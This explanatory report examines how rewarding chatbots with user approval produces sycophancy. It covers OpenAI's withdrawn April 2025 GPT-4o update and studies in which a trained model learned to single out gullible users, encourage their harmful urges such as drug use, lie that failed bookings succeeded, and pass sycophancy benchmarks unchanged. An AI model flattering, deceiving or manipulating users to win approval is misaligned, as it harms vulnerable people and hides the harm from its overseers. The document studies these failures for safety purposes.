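Members of a small group face a greater privacy risk because they are easier to single out from their linked answers, even without names attached. They may also have more reason to refuse linking. If poorer students refuse more often than richer ones, the linked sample will contain too few of the people it was meant to find. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by collecting no more than the question requires, and an anonymous three-way choice may be enough to learn that a group exists. To give its members a different answer, a chatbot still needs some way to recognise them, or it has to ask.

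## User approval as a reward when some users are vulnerable

A chatbot that can recognise members of a small group may serve them better, but it may also learn to exploit them. This risk arises when developers train it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, which makes the user's approval a proxy for the user's benefit. The two usually agree when someone wants a working recipe or a corrected spreadsheet. But a user who is in crisis, losing touch with reality or heavily dependent on the chatbot may approve of a reply that makes things worse, and the reward does not account for the user's state of mind.

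The students who needed the grant information voted for what was good for them, and pooling the votes caused the error. But a vulnerable user can vote for something that is bad for them, so approval is an invalid target.

### One user in a thousand

Suppose one user in a thousand is vulnerable and 80% of all ratings are thumbs-up. An update makes the chatbot more agreeable, which harms the vulnerable users and raises approval among everyone else to 82%. The vulnerable users may notice the harm and stop approving, or they may like the new replies.

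| Approval after the update | Vulnerable users notice the harm | Vulnerable users like the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | 82% | 82% |
| Vulnerable users | 0% | 95% |
| Everyone | 81.92% | 82.01% |

The update looks like an improvement of about two points whether or not the vulnerable users notice the harm. If they do, they lower the overall figure by only 0.08 points. Even if nobody else's approval had changed, a developer would need about two million ratings of each version for a fall of that size to reach two standard errors.

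Comparing approval between vulnerable users and other users would reveal the harm if vulnerable users noticed it. If they like the replies, they would instead appear to be the most satisfied users, and collecting more ratings would not correct this. Minimising the worst-fraction loss would not help either, because users who approve have a low loss. The developer needs a measure of benefit other than approval, such as a clinician's opinion of the replies or the user's later health.

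### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

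Several checks before the release failed to stop it. The model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares ratings and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.

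OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model and judge it against the company's written principles. Some said it "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to a second measure of whether the model benefited users. The company released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

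OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update over 24 and 25 April. By the end of Sunday 27 April it had changed the system prompt to correct the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to try some versions on volunteers first. In an earlier announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

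These accounts are good evidence that rewarding approval contributed to sycophancy, but they do not show that vulnerable users gave the favourable ratings or that the update harmed them. OpenAI raised mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns, but it did not publish ratings broken down by users' state of mind or a count of people harmed. It is reasonable to infer that vulnerable users had the most to lose, but the A/B results would look the same if nearly everyone enjoys being agreed with.

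### Training on simulated approval

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a minority of users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the model more likely to reply as it had in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the lowest-rated sixteenth. The researchers built four environments.

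| Environment | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
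| Political questions | Asks about a politicised topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win that user's approval. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, so they reran that environment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The model received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

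When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A model trained with 10% gameable users told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small dose to get through his shifts. The researchers then gave the model the same case with notes describing the man as willing to examine his addiction, and in its written reasoning it planned to warn him about relapsing.

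### Why rarity offers little protection

Let p be the probability that a particular user is gameable, given everything the model knows about that user. A harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers another user's by l. It earns a higher expected rating than a sound reply when

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

If the rating gained from a gameable user (g) equals the rating lost from any other user (l), a harmful reply raises the expected rating when the probability that the user is gameable (p) is above one half. Without information about individual users, p would be 2% for everyone, so harmful replies would lower the expected rating. If the notes reliably identify gameable users, p is close to 1 for each of them, however few there are.

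Weaker cues work less well when gameable users are rare. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to push p above one half. If half are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough.

Williams and colleagues tested weaker cues only when half of the users were gameable. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by favourite colour. In another version, both groups opened with the same message, so the model had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. The researchers expect these figures to change with the mix of users. Their 2% result therefore applies to a chatbot with revealing notes about its users, and is weaker evidence about one that has to guess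 from a few messages. Chatbots increasingly keep such notes. OpenAI said in its account of the update that stored memories had worsened sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The model could detect which users were vulnerable, but people who judged it by average ratings could not. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which contain no notes about gullible users, did not help them. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no worse on these benchmarks than the original model. Even when every user was gameable, the scores often barely changed.

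Unlike the chatbot, a pulse oximeter lacks the relevant information, so giving it a measurement of skin pigment would help. Giving a chatbot more information about its users can make exploitation easier as long as approval is the reward, but taking that information away would also stop it from recognising someone in crisis. It makes more sense to change the reward and give the overseers the same information as the model, so that they can examine its replies to each kind of user.

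A judge with access to the training conversations might catch the behaviour. The language models Williams and colleagues used as judges could detect the harmful replies in therapy talk and political questions, but often missed the subtler ones in the other two environments. Only the developer can easily run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

### The mitigations

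Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In booking assistance, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. This was harder for the filter to detect.

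The behaviour also emerged in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and no real people took part. The researchers aimed to show that ordinary training on approval can lead to targeting, and the study does not show how often this happens in commercial products.

### How many users are at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the broadest estimates. The table also shows how much a new version of GPT-5 reduced undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians on difficult conversations.

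| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

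OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 real cases and 9,993 other people, so 94% of its alarms would be false. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include error rates for its own detector.

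Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. In about one in 1,300, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This and other kinds of potential harm were more common when users were more vulnerable.

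The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. An earlier screening step also missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. The figures are therefore rough, and other chatbots may have different rates.

Clinical records are more reliable about diagnosis but capture far fewer cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental-health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes said their psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The true number could be much higher, because the search could find only cases that clinicians had written down.

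For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, so a developer could not have identified them from an existing diagnosis of psychosis. Many may not have known they were at risk.

Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The timing alone does not show that GPT-4o was responsible, since more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbot use was growing. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the wider evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis either.

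### Do vulnerable users approve?

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values and often regretted it.

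Approval therefore seems to reflect only the harm that users notice. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, should help when someone regrets sending a message. It may help less with delusions, because most users who adopted false beliefs kept them, at least within the conversation. The ratings are only suggestive, since each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker replies.

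### Does better training help?

General training for good behaviour may not be enough to reduce harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. This selection did not change the share of harmful replies much.

Training aimed at these situations does better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 not to affirm delusional beliefs, among other things, with help from more than 170 clinicians who wrote ideal answers and rated replies. In OpenAI's automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, 92% of the new version's replies were rated acceptable, up from 27% for the version released that August. The clinicians' ratings in the table show smaller gains, but they compare the new version with GPT-4o instead. Clinicians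 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

This training also covered crisis support and referrals, so the results do not isolate the effect of reducing agreement. The evaluation covered only the replies, so it is still unknown whether vulnerable users are any better off.

### Sycophancy may harm most users

Explaining why user approval fails as a reward may not require a hidden group. If sycophancy is bad for most people and most people like it, user approval is the wrong target for everybody.

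In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were in the right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). Yet they rated its replies 9% higher for quality. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effects, and the researchers concluded that anyone can be susceptible. The published version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also reports that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

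If this explanation is right, developers can find the harm in an ordinary sample of users, as long as they measure something better than approval. But the experiments do not rule out a hidden group that suffers much more. If that group were one in a thousand people, a random sample of 800 would contain, on average, fewer than one member of it. Becoming less willing to apologise is also a much milder harm than developing a delusion.

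Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that even delusions do not require a vulnerable user. In their simulations, a perfectly rational user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round has three steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
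2. The chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the stated opinion, whether or not it is true.
3. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

With the researchers' settings, each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the claim it supports by 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of the false claim once 12 more replies have supported it than opposed it. When every reply was sycophantic, about half of the simulated users reached that point within 100 rounds. When only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users still reached it than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning users about sycophancy each reduced the number, but neither brought it down to the level of an impartial chatbot.

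The simulated users start out identical, but chance early in the conversation leads some to become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. A minority can therefore be harmed even when users do not differ beforehand. The missing variable would then be the course of the conversation, which the chatbot has access to but an average rating leaves out. Prior beliefs still matter, since users who start with more confidence in the truth are less likely to become sure of the falsehood.

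The two explanations are compatible. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The hospital records fit this better than the idea that everyone is equally at risk. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.
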